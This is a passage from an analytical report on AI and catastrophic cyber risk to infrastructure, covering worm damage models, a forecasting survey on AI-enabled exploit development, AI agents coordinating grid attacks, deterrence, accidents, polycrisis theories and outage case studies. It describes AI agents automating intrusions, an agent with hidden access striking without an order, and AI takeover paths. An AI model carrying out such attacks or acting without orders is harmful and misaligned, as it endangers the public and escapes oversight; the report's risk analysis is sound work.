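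Few published damage figures for worms come with an explanation of how they were calculated. Halstead and Righetti found one academic study of NotPetya that explained its calculations. The study estimated losses of $1.8 billion for eight companies that the worm hit directly and $7.3 billion for businesses further down their supply chains. They settle on about $10 billion in damage for NotPetya and $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry.

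Either worm could have been much worse. Halstead and Righetti judge that the worst versions would have cost around $100 billion in 2017. Security has improved since, and they use $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm released today. A simple extrapolation gives a much higher figure. If WannaCry had kept doubling every 1.2 hours and met no patched machines, it would have reached all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers within another 13 hours, and multiplying by the cost per machine gives $3.9 trillion. They reject that figure for good reasons. Defenders would have begun disconnecting machines long before then, and a company that has already closed because a tenth of its computers are down loses much less when the rest fail.

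#### The scarce ingredient

The leaked tools mattered because they supplied the hardest part. Halstead and Righetti call it an "elite exploit", meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw and has four properties:

- It works without the victim clicking on anything.
- It lets the attacker run programs on the machine from a distance.
- It gives the attacker an administrator's control or more.
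- It is effective on more than 10 million systems.

Such exploits sell for millions of dollars, mostly to governments. Most of the experts and forecasters Halstead and Righetti consulted agreed that making one is much harder than all the other work of building a worm.

Willingness to attack is much less scarce. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers released many worms, some apparently to show off. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 reached about 50 million computers. Then email filters and automatic updates made this too hard for individuals, and the two big worms of 2017 came from states.

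Halstead and Righetti combine ability and willingness in a simple model. They sort attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class *i*, the chance of a major worm attack in a given year is

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

and the chance of at least one attack from any class is

P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying P(attack) by the damage a worm would do gives the expected damage for the year.

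In their middle estimates, Halstead and Righetti give a professional hacker working alone a 0.1% chance of making an elite exploit and an 8% chance of managing the rest of the work. They think it 85% likely that at least one such hacker would be willing. Multiplying these figures gives about a 0.007% chance of a successful attack each year. If AI raised the 0.1% to 25% and changed nothing else, the yearly chance would rise about 250-fold, to 1.7%. For a worm that did $100 billion of damage, that would add about $1.7 billion a year to expected losses.

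#### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti also ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They recruited superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and cybersecurity experts who were easy to reach. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts replied. In the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters replied again but only 4 experts did. The respondents read a 16-page version of the report that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates.

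The survey compared a world without further progress in AI with one that had what Halstead and Righetti call "Elite Exploit Uplift". In that second world, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers working alone could use AI to make an elite exploit within three months. Unless a question specified otherwise, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

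| Forecast for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, with uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-destroying worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The forecast increases from AI progress deserve more trust than the forecast levels of damage. Two worms since 2009 have done more than $1 billion of damage, an average of around $1 billion a year, so Halstead and Righetti think that even the forecasts without AI progress are too high. But rare disasters can account for much of the expected damage in a forecast. The median respondent in each group gave worms about a 0.1% chance of doing between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, which alone adds $1 billion to $10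 billion to expected losses. There is little evidence about whether that chance should be 0.1% or 0.01%.

The respondents also disagreed about motives. When asked whether any team of about ten experienced hackers would release such a worm if it could, the median superforecaster gave a probability of 90% and the median expert gave 60%. Halstead and Righetti gave 4%. They reason that criminal gangs of this size have avoided widely destructive worms because these attract police attention. That wave included four experts, so the expert median could change considerably if one of them changed their answer.

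The median expert and the median superforecaster thought that two policies would each reduce the risk compared with releasing the model for anyone to download, though individual answers varied widely. Under one, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse such requests and guards against attempts to get round the refusals. Under the other, vetted defenders, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta, get the unrestricted model four months before everyone else. Respondents expected refusals to stop mainly less skilled attackers, since a strong group might steal the model. Several doubted that four months would be enough. Software companies may write a repair quickly with AI's help, but customers still have to install it, and Halstead and Righetti expect the added danger to be greatest before they do.

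Halstead and Righetti now consider the survey's dates for Elite Exploit Uplift too late. The report's summary gives 2031 as the median expert's forecast and 2029 as the median superforecaster's, while a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. When people answered the survey, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared in April 2026, produced a working exploit 181 times on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. None of Mythos's published exploits had all four elite properties, but Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that a freely downloadable model as strong as Mythos, without safeguards, would bring about the uplift they describe.

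### Two different obstacles

| | Grid attack | Data-destroying worm |
|---|---|---|
| Damage studied | $100 billion | About $10 billion to $150 billion |
| Main obstacle | Coordinating many skills against dozens to hundreds of targets | Making one rare kind of exploit |
| Who may be able to do it now | The most capable states | The most capable states and perhaps a few others |
| Who would be willing | Few states outside a war | Probably some individuals |
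| What fails first | Electricity | Computers and the data on them |

An AI model that is very good at one task could enable a lone hacker to make a worm. It would help much less with an attack on the grid, where solving any one difficulty leaves all the others. The tests AI companies already run on finding and exploiting flaws are therefore good evidence about the risk of worms but weak evidence about the risk of long blackouts.

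Worms are the more immediate danger, but they are unlikely to cause mass death. Technicians can wipe and reload infected computers, and most pumps and breakers keep working when office computers lose their files. Some people would die if hospitals lost their systems for long, as some hospitals did in 2017. Halstead and Righetti leave physical destruction out of their estimates and think it would be very hard to achieve with a worm. Their example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that broke centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. That operation targeted a single plant, and a former head of the CIA put its cost at $1 billion to $2 billion, including mock centrifuges to practise on.

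A more dangerous weapon would spread like a worm and keep machinery out of operation at every site it reached, causing a common-mode failure across many utilities without a separate break-in at each. Neither GovAI study gives a probability for such an attack. Halstead and Righetti restrict their model to worms that can't rewrite themselves after release, so the figures above don't cover a worm carrying an AI agent that adapts it to each network it enters.

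### Whether AI agents could do the coordinating

If a shortage of skilled people protects the grid, large teams of AI agents threaten that protection. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons why states have seldom achieved broad and lasting effects by hacking: they couldn't predict the effects with confidence, secrecy rules complicated the work, and they couldn't assemble enough experts to mount sophisticated attacks at scale. Of these three constraints, AI agents most directly affect the shortage of experts.

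AI agents have already done some of this work. Just Security recounts how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 against roughly thirty targets around the world and automated most of the operation. That number is within the range van der Merwe has in mind. However, 5 break-ins out of 30 attempts would each count as a success for a spy but might achieve nothing for someone trying to bring down a grid.

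Attackers can make up for unreliable attacks by attempting more of them, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that a blackout requires 50 sites to fail at the same moment and that each attempt has a 90% chance of working. Attackers with only enough people for 50 attempts would succeed at all 50 about 0.5% of the time. If agents let them attack 100 sites, with only a 60% chance at each, they would bring down at least 50 about 98% of the time. Agents may therefore weaken the coordination limit more by making extra attacks possible than by planning perfectly.

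More attacks also mean more chances of discovery. If each of the 100 intrusions had a 2% chance of being discovered beforehand, there would be an 87% chance that defenders would find at least one, and they could then warn everyone else. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but attempts by agents running on the same model might not be. The agents could all make the same mistake, or all find the same flaw in equipment from one supplier.

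The cost of AI could favour either side. The think-tank report *Tipping the Scales* (2025) points out that the strongest AI is expensive to run, so defenders may be unable to afford it for everything they must protect, while attackers can concentrate on one part. This advantage is greatest for a thief who needs only one way in, but an attacker who has to reach hundreds of sites and stay there must pay for a lot of computing too.

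The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that hundreds of AI agents can work together on an attack, though the target was software, not electrical machinery. Agents attacking substations couldn't easily reuse what they learned at one on the next, because two substations may differ in equipment, settings and wiring. Attackers also can't rehearse a continental blackout except in simulation, which would be only as good as their information about the real grid. The AI models in Frenos's tests were given that information and didn't have to find it.

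Keeping a grid down for a week would be harder still. Once operators know they are under attack, they can disconnect computers and send crews to work the breakers by hand, as they did in Ukraine. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta, interviewed for Axios' *The Big One* (2026), worries that attackers with AI might also disable backup systems to slow the recovery. That would delay the crews, but they could still drive to the substations. To cause an outage lasting weeks, attackers would probably have to break equipment faster than anyone could replace it.

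AI agents could therefore remove much of the shortage of labour, which van der Merwe considers the decisive limit. Attackers would still lack site knowledge, risk discovery and have to contend with repair crews. But the factor of 10,000 between the record and his scenario is a weak guarantee of safety, because part of it reflects a scarcity of experts that better models are steadily reducing.

### Deterrence, war and accidents

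GovAI believes that some states may already be able to carry out the $100 billion grid attack, and that the prospect of retaliation or escalation restrains them. It is unclear how the risk would change if AI made the attack easier for them. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, told Axios that the United States would respond to a direct attack, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expects a big attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because using up the best weapons on everything at once makes no sense.

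The former CIA director Michael Hayden was less reassuring, calling an attack on an unprecedented scale certain, perhaps within one to five years, and naming Russia as a possible culprit. But a blackout ten times the size of Ukraine's would fulfil that prediction and still be hundreds of times smaller than van der Merwe's.

War weakens deterrence, because the retaliation may already have started. When American forces seized Venezuela's president in January 2026, much of Caracas went dark, and Georgia Tech attributes the blackout to manipulation of the city's electricity control systems. The United States risked little retaliation there, so a war between the most capable states would be a better test. Halstead and Righetti cite forecasts of a 0.4% to 4% chance of such a war each year. They guess that a state in one would have a 20% to 50% chance of releasing a destructive worm, which makes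 the overall chance 0.1% to 2% a year. Both sides would probably have nuclear weapons, so it would be hard to attribute deaths in the war to AI.

The threat of retaliation would do little to deter a hobbyist whom nobody can identify, a terrorist who expects to die or an AI system with no territory to strike. The Center for AI Safety warns that an AI able to carry out an attack on critical infrastructure from start to finish could be a superweapon comparable to nuclear arms and easier to acquire. If small groups could get one, the deterrence that has worked between states would not stop them. Van der Merwe replies that an AI system that let less skilled attackers mount a $100 billion grid attack would probably pose more serious risks in other fields as well. If that is right, by the time almost anyone could attack infrastructure, the grid would not be the worst worry, which counts against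 the claim that infrastructure is the greater danger.

An accident needs no motive, and the former officials who spoke to Axios tended to think accidental escalation at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Nakasone described a state that breaks into another country's food or water systems, intending only to wait there, but loses control of an AI agent and causes an outage. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, fears that people will trust an AI's account of an attack enough to retaliate based on it. Worms have already behaved in ways their makers did not intend. NotPetya did much of its damage outside its intended target, and WannaCry may have got out before it was ready.

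States are now giving such work to agents. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt agentic AI for both "network defense and disruption", as Just Security notes. The most likely accident is a local one, such as an agent mistakenly shutting down a single waterworks. A worse one could happen if an agent already had hidden access to hundreds of sites and instructions to strike them together if war came. Because its owners would have coordinated the attack in advance, a mistaken order, or the agent acting without one, could set it off. Deterrence would not prevent such an attack, because no government would have chosen to launch it.

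### How far a week's blackout is from a collapse

Even the $100 billion attack is small compared with a civilisational collapse. If 8 billion people lost power for six months, they would lose about 1.5 trillion person-days of power, some 2,000 times as many as in van der Merwe's blackout. At the lower end, Gonzales, Ito and Reguant describe a fuel shortage in March 2026 that left about ten million Cubans without power for some 29 hours.

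| Outage | People and time | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 (attack) | 225,000 customers, up to 6 hours | About 140,000 |
| Cuba, 2026 (fuel shortage) | 10 million people, 29 hours | 12 million |
| Lloyd's scenario | 93 million people, about 4 days | 370 million |
| $100 billion grid attack | 100 million people, 7 days | 700 million |
| Worldwide collapse | 8 billion people, 6 months | 1.5 trillion |

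The factor of 2,000 combines 80 times as many people with 26 times as much time. Reaching that many people would require attacking more grids. No power line joins North America to Europe or Asia, so a cascade that began in Ohio could not reach Germany, and attackers would have to start again on each continent or find a flaw common to all of them. They would also have to stay ahead of repair crews for months. Johansmeyer (2025) notes that the damage from cyberattacks is often reversible, which makes an outage harder to sustain than to start.

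The two factors also interact, because a worldwide outage would leave no neighbouring region to send help and so would last longer. An attack 2,000 times the size therefore needn't be 2,000 times as difficult. It could be easier than that if one flaw gave access to every grid, or much harder if each grid needed its own large team of specialists.

Person-days are a rough measure. They give the same score to 700 million people without power for one day and to 3.8 million without it for six months. Most people would be back to normal within days of the first blackout, while a large city might empty during the second. Person-days also don't count physical damage, so two blackouts can score the same even if one leaves the grid intact and the other leaves it short of transformers and liable to fail again all winter. NotPetya scores almost nothing, although it caused $10 billion of damage.

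The biggest omission is the other services that fail along with the power. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* opens with an imagined day in 2030 when Americans can't withdraw money or buy food and petrol, the phones are dead, aircraft can't fly and hospitals are running down their backup power. Such a day would do far more harm than a power cut that affected as many people for as long but left shops and phones working. Johansmeyer compared past blackouts and found no significant civil unrest, but that doesn't establish how people would behave in the second month of an outage that had also cut off their water and wages.

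An outage could also kill a tenth of humanity without reaching the whole world. Two billion people without power for six months would amount to 365 billion person-days, about 500 times the figure for van der Merwe's blackout and a quarter of the figure for a collapse. Such an outage would count as a catastrophe only if about 800 million people died, and that would depend less on the hackers than on how much food was stored and whether anyone could still transport it.

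## Checking for failures that need no attacker

Deterrence, the risk of discovery and a shortage of experts hold attackers back, but none prevents an accident. If grid operators, banks and hospitals come to rely on AI, a fault in it could shut down a service that no enemy had the means to attack. Analysts can study accidents one at a time, asking how far each failure spread and how soon the service came back, or they can ask whether many small failures wear a society down until it can't recover from one more. Slow decline is mostly conjecture, whereas single accidents leave good records, but anyone who studied only single accidents would miss the decline if it were happening. It therefore makes sense to start with the theory of decline and then check it against the records. Analysts go wrong at this step when they mistake a run of bad luck for a trend or assume that an explanation is probable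 because it is plausible.

### How small harms could add up

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes it abruptly. In the best-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over computers, then factories and power stations, and each gain makes the next one easier. Her accumulative hypothesis needs no superintelligence. It has four steps:

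1. Various AI systems do limited harm in separate places, for example through faulty software, forged news or lost jobs.
2. The harms interact and use up some of society's ability to correct itself, so each new one does more damage.
3. A modest disturbance, which a healthy society would absorb, pushes the weakened systems past a threshold.
4. Failures spread between the economy, politics and the military, reinforce one another and end in a collapse that nobody can undo.

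The two hypotheses also differ in how harm spreads. A superintelligence with access to everything could disrupt all of it, whereas ordinary AI systems each affect a particular cluster of institutions. Their harms would have to combine and reinforce one another before they threatened civilisation as a whole.

Kasirzadeh sets her worked example in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, forged media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and rival blocs have split the world economy. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information resist efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

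The example doesn't fit the hypothesis very well. A simultaneous attack on three continents is too large to count as a modest trigger, since it would be a disaster for a healthy society too. It is also deliberate, and the attackers would face all the obstacles that make a week-long blackout in one country so hard to cause. A better test would be whether a small, accidental trigger, such as a bad software update, would do far more damage in the weakened world of 2040 than it would today.

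Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that harm can spread around the world, but trade and production recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that the harm would be permanent.

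### What the polycrisis model adds

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) breaks the idea into three claims that a reader can accept or reject separately: that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, that interactions between these harms will make the total much larger than their sum, and that the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

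The main thing Bales adds is an explanation of why the harms would interact at all. He argues that some of them would reduce society's capacity to deal with any of the others, and describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and public patience. At its peaks, Covid left British health services with little spare capacity.
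- Rich people can buy their way out of the harm, for example with private hospitals, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
- Disinformation and rapid change make it hard for people to agree on what is going wrong.

Exhaustion probably matters most for infrastructure, because the same engineers, spare parts and emergency budgets have to serve every breakdown.

Bales also points out that accidents happen without AI, so AI makes matters worse only if it causes more accidental harm than whatever it replaced. Operators might adopt an AI because it is cheaper, even though it makes more mistakes than people do. Or the AI might make fewer mistakes, but each one could bring down a whole connected system instead of a single part. This second possibility is easy to miss in accident statistics, because the number of failures would fall while the danger grew.

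Bales treats a polycrisis as a failure plausible enough to need attention, like those NASA studies when it plans a mission. He doesn't say that it will happen, or that it is the most probable future. He assumes a world in which no single actor dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent has limitless ambitions. He deliberately leaves out the good that AI might do, such as strengthening cyber defence. He accepts that harms can also weaken one another, for instance if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation.

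Bales's model also supports the infrastructure route less than one might expect. He describes three paths from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a gradual handover of decisions to AI, and an AI takeover that succeeds because society is already weak. Damage to infrastructure contributes to that weakness, but none of the three paths requires electricity or food supplies to fail for long, and each could leave people permanently disempowered while the electricity stays on.

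### How far critical systems depend on AI

Neither theory has much to do with infrastructure unless its operators come to depend on AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, finds that American operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to guard against its risks. AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. But AI itself needs electricity, water and telecommunications, so a power cut could disable some of the tools that engineers would use to restore power.

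Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace staff gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in during a failure or return to the old way of working. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed them to cyberattacks that they still struggle to handle. They propose acting now, before the changes become too expensive, by applying the practices that already make other critical technology resilient. Kolasky is more specific in *From Code to Concrete*, where he wants operators and governments to map the systems that AI runs on, harden them, and stress-test them to check that a failure in one component doesn't spread.

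Grid operators have been more cautious than the Carnegie study might suggest. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites surveys by the International Energy Agency in which 70% of grid operators used AI for managing and planning their equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it for advice. If AI used this way fails, the operator loses some advice but the power stays on. The surveys predate most of the progress in AI agents in 2026, so the share using AI in daily operations is probably higher now.

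An AI system that only gives advice can end up in control without anyone deciding that it should. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a review of 74 studies in health care, aviation and the armed forces, which found that human oversight got worse once an automated system had offered an answer. A grid controller who has repeatedly accepted good advice from such a system may also accept bad advice.

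A control room's AI may also help least in an emergency, just when staff who have lost practice would need to take over. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI copes with the kinds of uncertainty that statistics can represent but struggles in cascading failures and crises, which go beyond what its designers trained it for. They recommend limiting the AI's autonomy and matching the type of human oversight to the task's complexity and the severity of a possible mistake.

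### One model behind many services

Most AI tools run on models from a handful of companies that train those models on much of the same data. ARI cites a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that this "algorithmic monoculture" makes correlated, or common-mode, failures more likely.

This matters even if the shared model is very reliable, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 electricity companies each use an AI tool that fails badly on one day in a thousand. If the tools are unrelated, the chance that three or more companies have a failure on the same day is about one in a million. If all 20 use the same model and every failure comes from the model, they all fail together on one day in a thousand, or about once in three years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a shared failure leaves no working company to help the others, whereas a company using an unrelated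 tool can almost always get help from its neighbours.

Real companies would fall somewhere in between. Two utilities can use the same model for different jobs, with different data and different limits on what it may do, so a fault that matters to one may not affect the other. Nobody has published a count of how many American utilities depend on the same model for essential work. Such a count would be more useful than more general warnings about concentration.

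Shared AI also gets into infrastructure through ordinary software. ARI reports that GitHub Copilot wrote 46% of its users' code on average, and that one in five organisations in a 2026 survey had suffered serious security problems because of AI-generated code. A power company that bans AI from its control room may still run programs that AI helped write.

ARI wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, and Congress to let the government set minimum security standards for it. Most of ARI's report concerns enemies who might attack AI systems. Security rules alone would not deal with accidents, because a utility can have a perfectly secure connection to a model that gives bad advice.

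### Three accidents without AI

No accident has yet shown what happens when a widely used AI model fails inside critical infrastructure. The closest comparisons are three large failures from 2024 and 2025. AI caused none of them, but they show how quickly a fault can spread through shared or connected systems and how long repairs take.

| Accident | Who or what was affected | Cause | Time to restore |
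|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | A faulty update to security software | About 10 days for 99% of them |
| Virginia data centres, July 2024 | About 60 data centres using 1,500 MW | Similar protective settings reacted to the same voltage dips | Minutes for the grid, hours for the data centres |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | About 55 million people | Rising voltage made power stations disconnect one after another | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |

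#### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed its customers' Windows computers and kept them from restarting. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix the machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency lines stopped working.

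The computers failed together because they all ran the same program, not because one infected another. The accident shows that one supplier's mistake can interrupt services on several continents in little more than an hour. Power stations and waterworks mostly kept running, so it isn't evidence of how people would cope without electricity or water.

A bad change to a shared AI model might be easier to reverse, because many customers use the model on its developer's own servers, where the developer can restore the old version for everyone at once. But the change might take much longer to notice. Unlike a crashed computer, a model that has started giving slightly worse advice looks much as it did before. Operators might act on that advice for weeks before anyone noticed.

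#### The Virginia data centres

Nine days before the CrowdStrike failure, equipment failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Automatic switches kept trying to reconnect the line, and the voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds. Many data centres had protective equipment that counted the dips and, after about three in a minute, switched the centres to backup power and kept them there. Around 1,500 megawatts of demand, more than a large nuclear reactor can supply, disappeared from the grid almost at once.

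A grid has to keep supply and demand in balance, so a sudden loss of demand is dangerous too. It pushes up the voltage and frequency, and if they rise too far, power stations disconnect to prevent damage. In Virginia the frequency rose by only about a twentieth of a hertz, operators soon brought the voltage down, and there was no wider blackout. Staff at the data centres then spent hours reconnecting them by hand.

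This case has the closest connection to AI, because AI is the main reason companies are building so many data centres. CSIS forecasts that American data-centre demand will grow from 4,000 megawatts to 84,000 by 2030. The grid coped with losing 1,500 megawatts, but it might not cope with losing 15,000. ARI warns that a larger unexpected disconnection could destabilise a whole region's power system. This could happen without anyone making a mistake on the day. In this case, each data centre acted sensibly to protect its own computers, and the danger came from so many disconnecting in the same second.

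The Virginia event doesn't show that such a cascade would occur, because none did. Grid companies can also remedy the problem fairly cheaply by requiring data centres to stay connected through short dips, or to disconnect and return in stages.

#### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal suffered a cascade on 28 April 2025. Just after half past twelve, the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high and some power stations disconnected to avoid damage. Those stations had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more of them disconnected. All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in about half a minute. The power lines to France disconnected automatically, which protected the rest of Europe.

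Trains stopped between stations, card payments failed, and mobile networks gradually failed during the afternoon as the batteries at the masts ran down. At least seven people died in Spain, several from home generator fumes. Engineers restarted the grid using hydroelectric stations that can start without outside power and electricity from France and Morocco.

The blackout amounted to at most about 37 million person-days without power. That figure assumes that all 55 million people were cut off for the full 16 hours, but many got their power back sooner. The accident was probably more than a hundred times as large as the worst blackout that hackers have caused, in Ukraine in 2015. It was at least 19 times smaller than the $100 billion attack that van der Merwe studied, and some 40,000 times smaller than a worldwide collapse.

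The Iberian blackout shows that an entire modern grid can fail within a minute without an attacker, as people who worry about accidents argue. It is also evidence against the idea that such a failure easily leads to collapse, since engineers restored power to two countries from a total shutdown in less than a day. But their equipment was intact and two neighbouring countries had electricity to spare, so we can't infer from this case how a restart would go without those advantages.

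### Six outages in six days

A cluster of outages in November 2026 came closer to the conditions that worry Kasirzadeh and Bales, with several failures coming before anyone had time to learn from the last. The technology analyst Kerravala (2026) lists them in *Six days, six outages*. On 12 November, Microsoft's email and office services failed in 74 countries for nearly 24 hours. The next day, a fault at Workday, whose software runs payroll and personnel systems, affected more than 10,000 companies, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States. United Airlines, the bank JPMorgan Chase and Apple had outages over the following four days.

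CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) reports that the ground stop lasted about five hours, and its sources blamed an update to the network that connects the air traffic control system. Airlines cancelled 12,462 flights that day. FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the stop as a precaution taken because of a technical problem. As at Colonial Pipeline, much of the disruption came from people choosing to stop a service they could no longer be sure was safe.

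Marcus (2026) argued in *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* that AI appeared to be partly responsible for the failures, although he had to drop the railway company Amtrak from his list because its trouble turned out to be separate. The causes Kerravala gives don't support a common explanation. They include a software bug from July, overloaded routers, a mistaken link between a backup system and live databases, and an internal update at Apple. None was a cyberattack, and as far as anyone can tell, they were unrelated. AI now writes so much of the industry's software that it may have written some of the faulty code, but confirming that would take evidence from the companies' own records.

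Of the six failures, Microsoft's is the most worrying evidence for the accumulative hypothesis. A bug that had lain dormant for four months spread around the world because the safeguards meant to confine problems to one region also failed. More than two years after the CrowdStrike accident, a single fault at one of the world's largest software companies could still reach all its customers. But nothing in these accounts suggests that one outage made the next more likely or slowed its repair. Six unrelated shocks in a week would seriously test a fragile society, yet most services were back within a day.

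### Whether harms compound or get repaired

The accumulative argument depends on a race between damage and repair, which a little arithmetic makes clearer. Let L be the share of its normal capacity that a society is missing just after a shock. Each new shock removes a further share d, and between shocks people repair a fraction r of whatever is missing. After the next shock, the loss is

L(next) = (1 − r) × L + d

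Suppose each shock removes a fraction d of original capacity, and people repair a fraction r of the accumulated damage before the next one. If d and r stay the same, the loss never exceeds d/r, however many shocks there are. If each shock removes 5% of capacity and people repair 80% of the damage before the next, the loss levels off at about 6%. If they repair only 10%, it climbs towards 50%.

A steady stream of harm is therefore not enough for collapse. Losses keep growing only if shocks get worse or more frequent, or if repairs slow down. Bales's four mechanisms are reasons to think repairs would slow down, because damage would wear out the people and institutions that carry them out. The hypothesis is strongest where a failure removes the means of repair, as the loss of telephones would.

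So far, failures like these have mostly led to repairs. After the 2024 accident, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages, so that a bad one would hit fewer machines. Spain approved rules that let wind and solar plants help control the voltage. The American grid's reliability body studied the Virginia event and told grid companies how to prepare for others like it. But each remedy dealt with one particular fault, and none made customers less dependent on a single security company or airlines less dependent on a single air traffic network. PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) reports that the last ground stop before November's was in January 2023. That one came from the failure of a different FAA computer system, and airlines still depended on a single network after the fault was repaired.

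The clearest evidence against the accumulative hypothesis would be outages that get no longer and no wider as operators hand more work to AI. It would also count against it if utilities could still run their plants by hand, and if an emergency in one sector didn't delay repairs in another. Recovery times that lengthened year after year for faults of similar size would support the hypothesis. Civilisation's survival so far is very weak evidence either way, because Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries before the final collapse.

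This makes the hypothesis hard to refute unless someone says in advance which measurements matter, because almost any short run of bad events can otherwise look like confirmation. Kasirzadeh partly accepts this. In reply to the objection that the process is too complex to predict, she calls for monitoring of thresholds and early warning signs, and for simulations to test the theory.

### Why its proponents give no probability

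Neither Kasirzadeh nor Bales estimates how likely any of this is. Kasirzadeh leaves probabilities to other work. She sets no thresholds, and the time axis on her diagram of rising risk has no dates or units. She notes that data on unprecedented events are scarce and that researchers still don't know how the different feedbacks interact. Bales argues that with so much at stake, a plausible path to catastrophe deserves investigation even if nobody can say how probable it is.

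That is a reasonable way to choose what to study, but it isn't enough for comparing two dangers. An estimate would have to combine the chances that damage outpaces repair, that a trigger arrives while society is weak, and that the collapse is permanent. Nobody has measured any of the three. The lack of an estimate doesn't mean the risk is zero, and a vivid scenario is no substitute for one.

For now, accumulation is better treated as a reason to adjust other estimates than as a separate danger with its own share of the risk. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, a worn-down society raises P(C), the chance of an infrastructure catastrophe, because a given attack or accident does more damage. It also lowers Q, the chance of avoiding a permanent loss afterwards. Bales's three paths raise the other term, the risk of an existential outcome without such a catastrophe. Adding a separate figure for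 "gradual collapse" to the figures for attacks and AI takeover would count some of the same futures twice.

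## Tracing a long outage to mass hunger

Researchers use the term "global catastrophic infrastructure loss" for a long power failure across most of the world that also stops the industry depending on electricity. Nobody has lived through one, so anyone estimating the deaths has to choose what to measure. Crop scientists have good data for estimating how much food farms would still grow. Whether that food would reach people matters more, but it is much harder to model because it depends on transport, governments and behaviour. According to *How catastrophes impact access to food*, from the non-profit Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), famines often happen where food exists but the people who need it can't get it. An estimate of deaths therefore has to start with the harvest and then account for how much of the food reaches people, so a 40% fall in yields can't simply be read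 as a 40% death rate.

### From the first hours to the second year

Within hours, cards and cash machines stop working, and water stops reaching the upper floors of tall buildings. The rest of a city has water until its tanks and towers run dry, often within a day or two. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, distinguish tight links between systems, where one failure causes the next in under 24 hours, from looser links, where the second failure takes days or months.

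Shops empty over the next few days. Supermarkets hold only a few days' supply of most foods because lorries restock them constantly, and frozen food soon spoils. Fewer lorries arrive because filling stations are not working. Water is the more urgent need, since people can survive for weeks without food but only a few days without water. Many would drink from rivers that now carry untreated sewage.

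After that, people depend on stored grain. *World Food Situation*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), forecasts that cereal stocks at the end of the 2026/27 season will equal 32.4% of a year's use, or just under four months. But people eat only part of the grain they use. Of the 1,574 million tonnes of maize, barley and other coarse grains that FAO expected the world to use in 2025/26, 927 million were for animals and only 234 million for human food. The reserves would last longer if people slaughtered most of their livestock and ate the grain themselves. The stocks, about 960 million tonnes, would feed 8.2 billion people for a little over six months at 600 grams each a day, roughly enough to live on.

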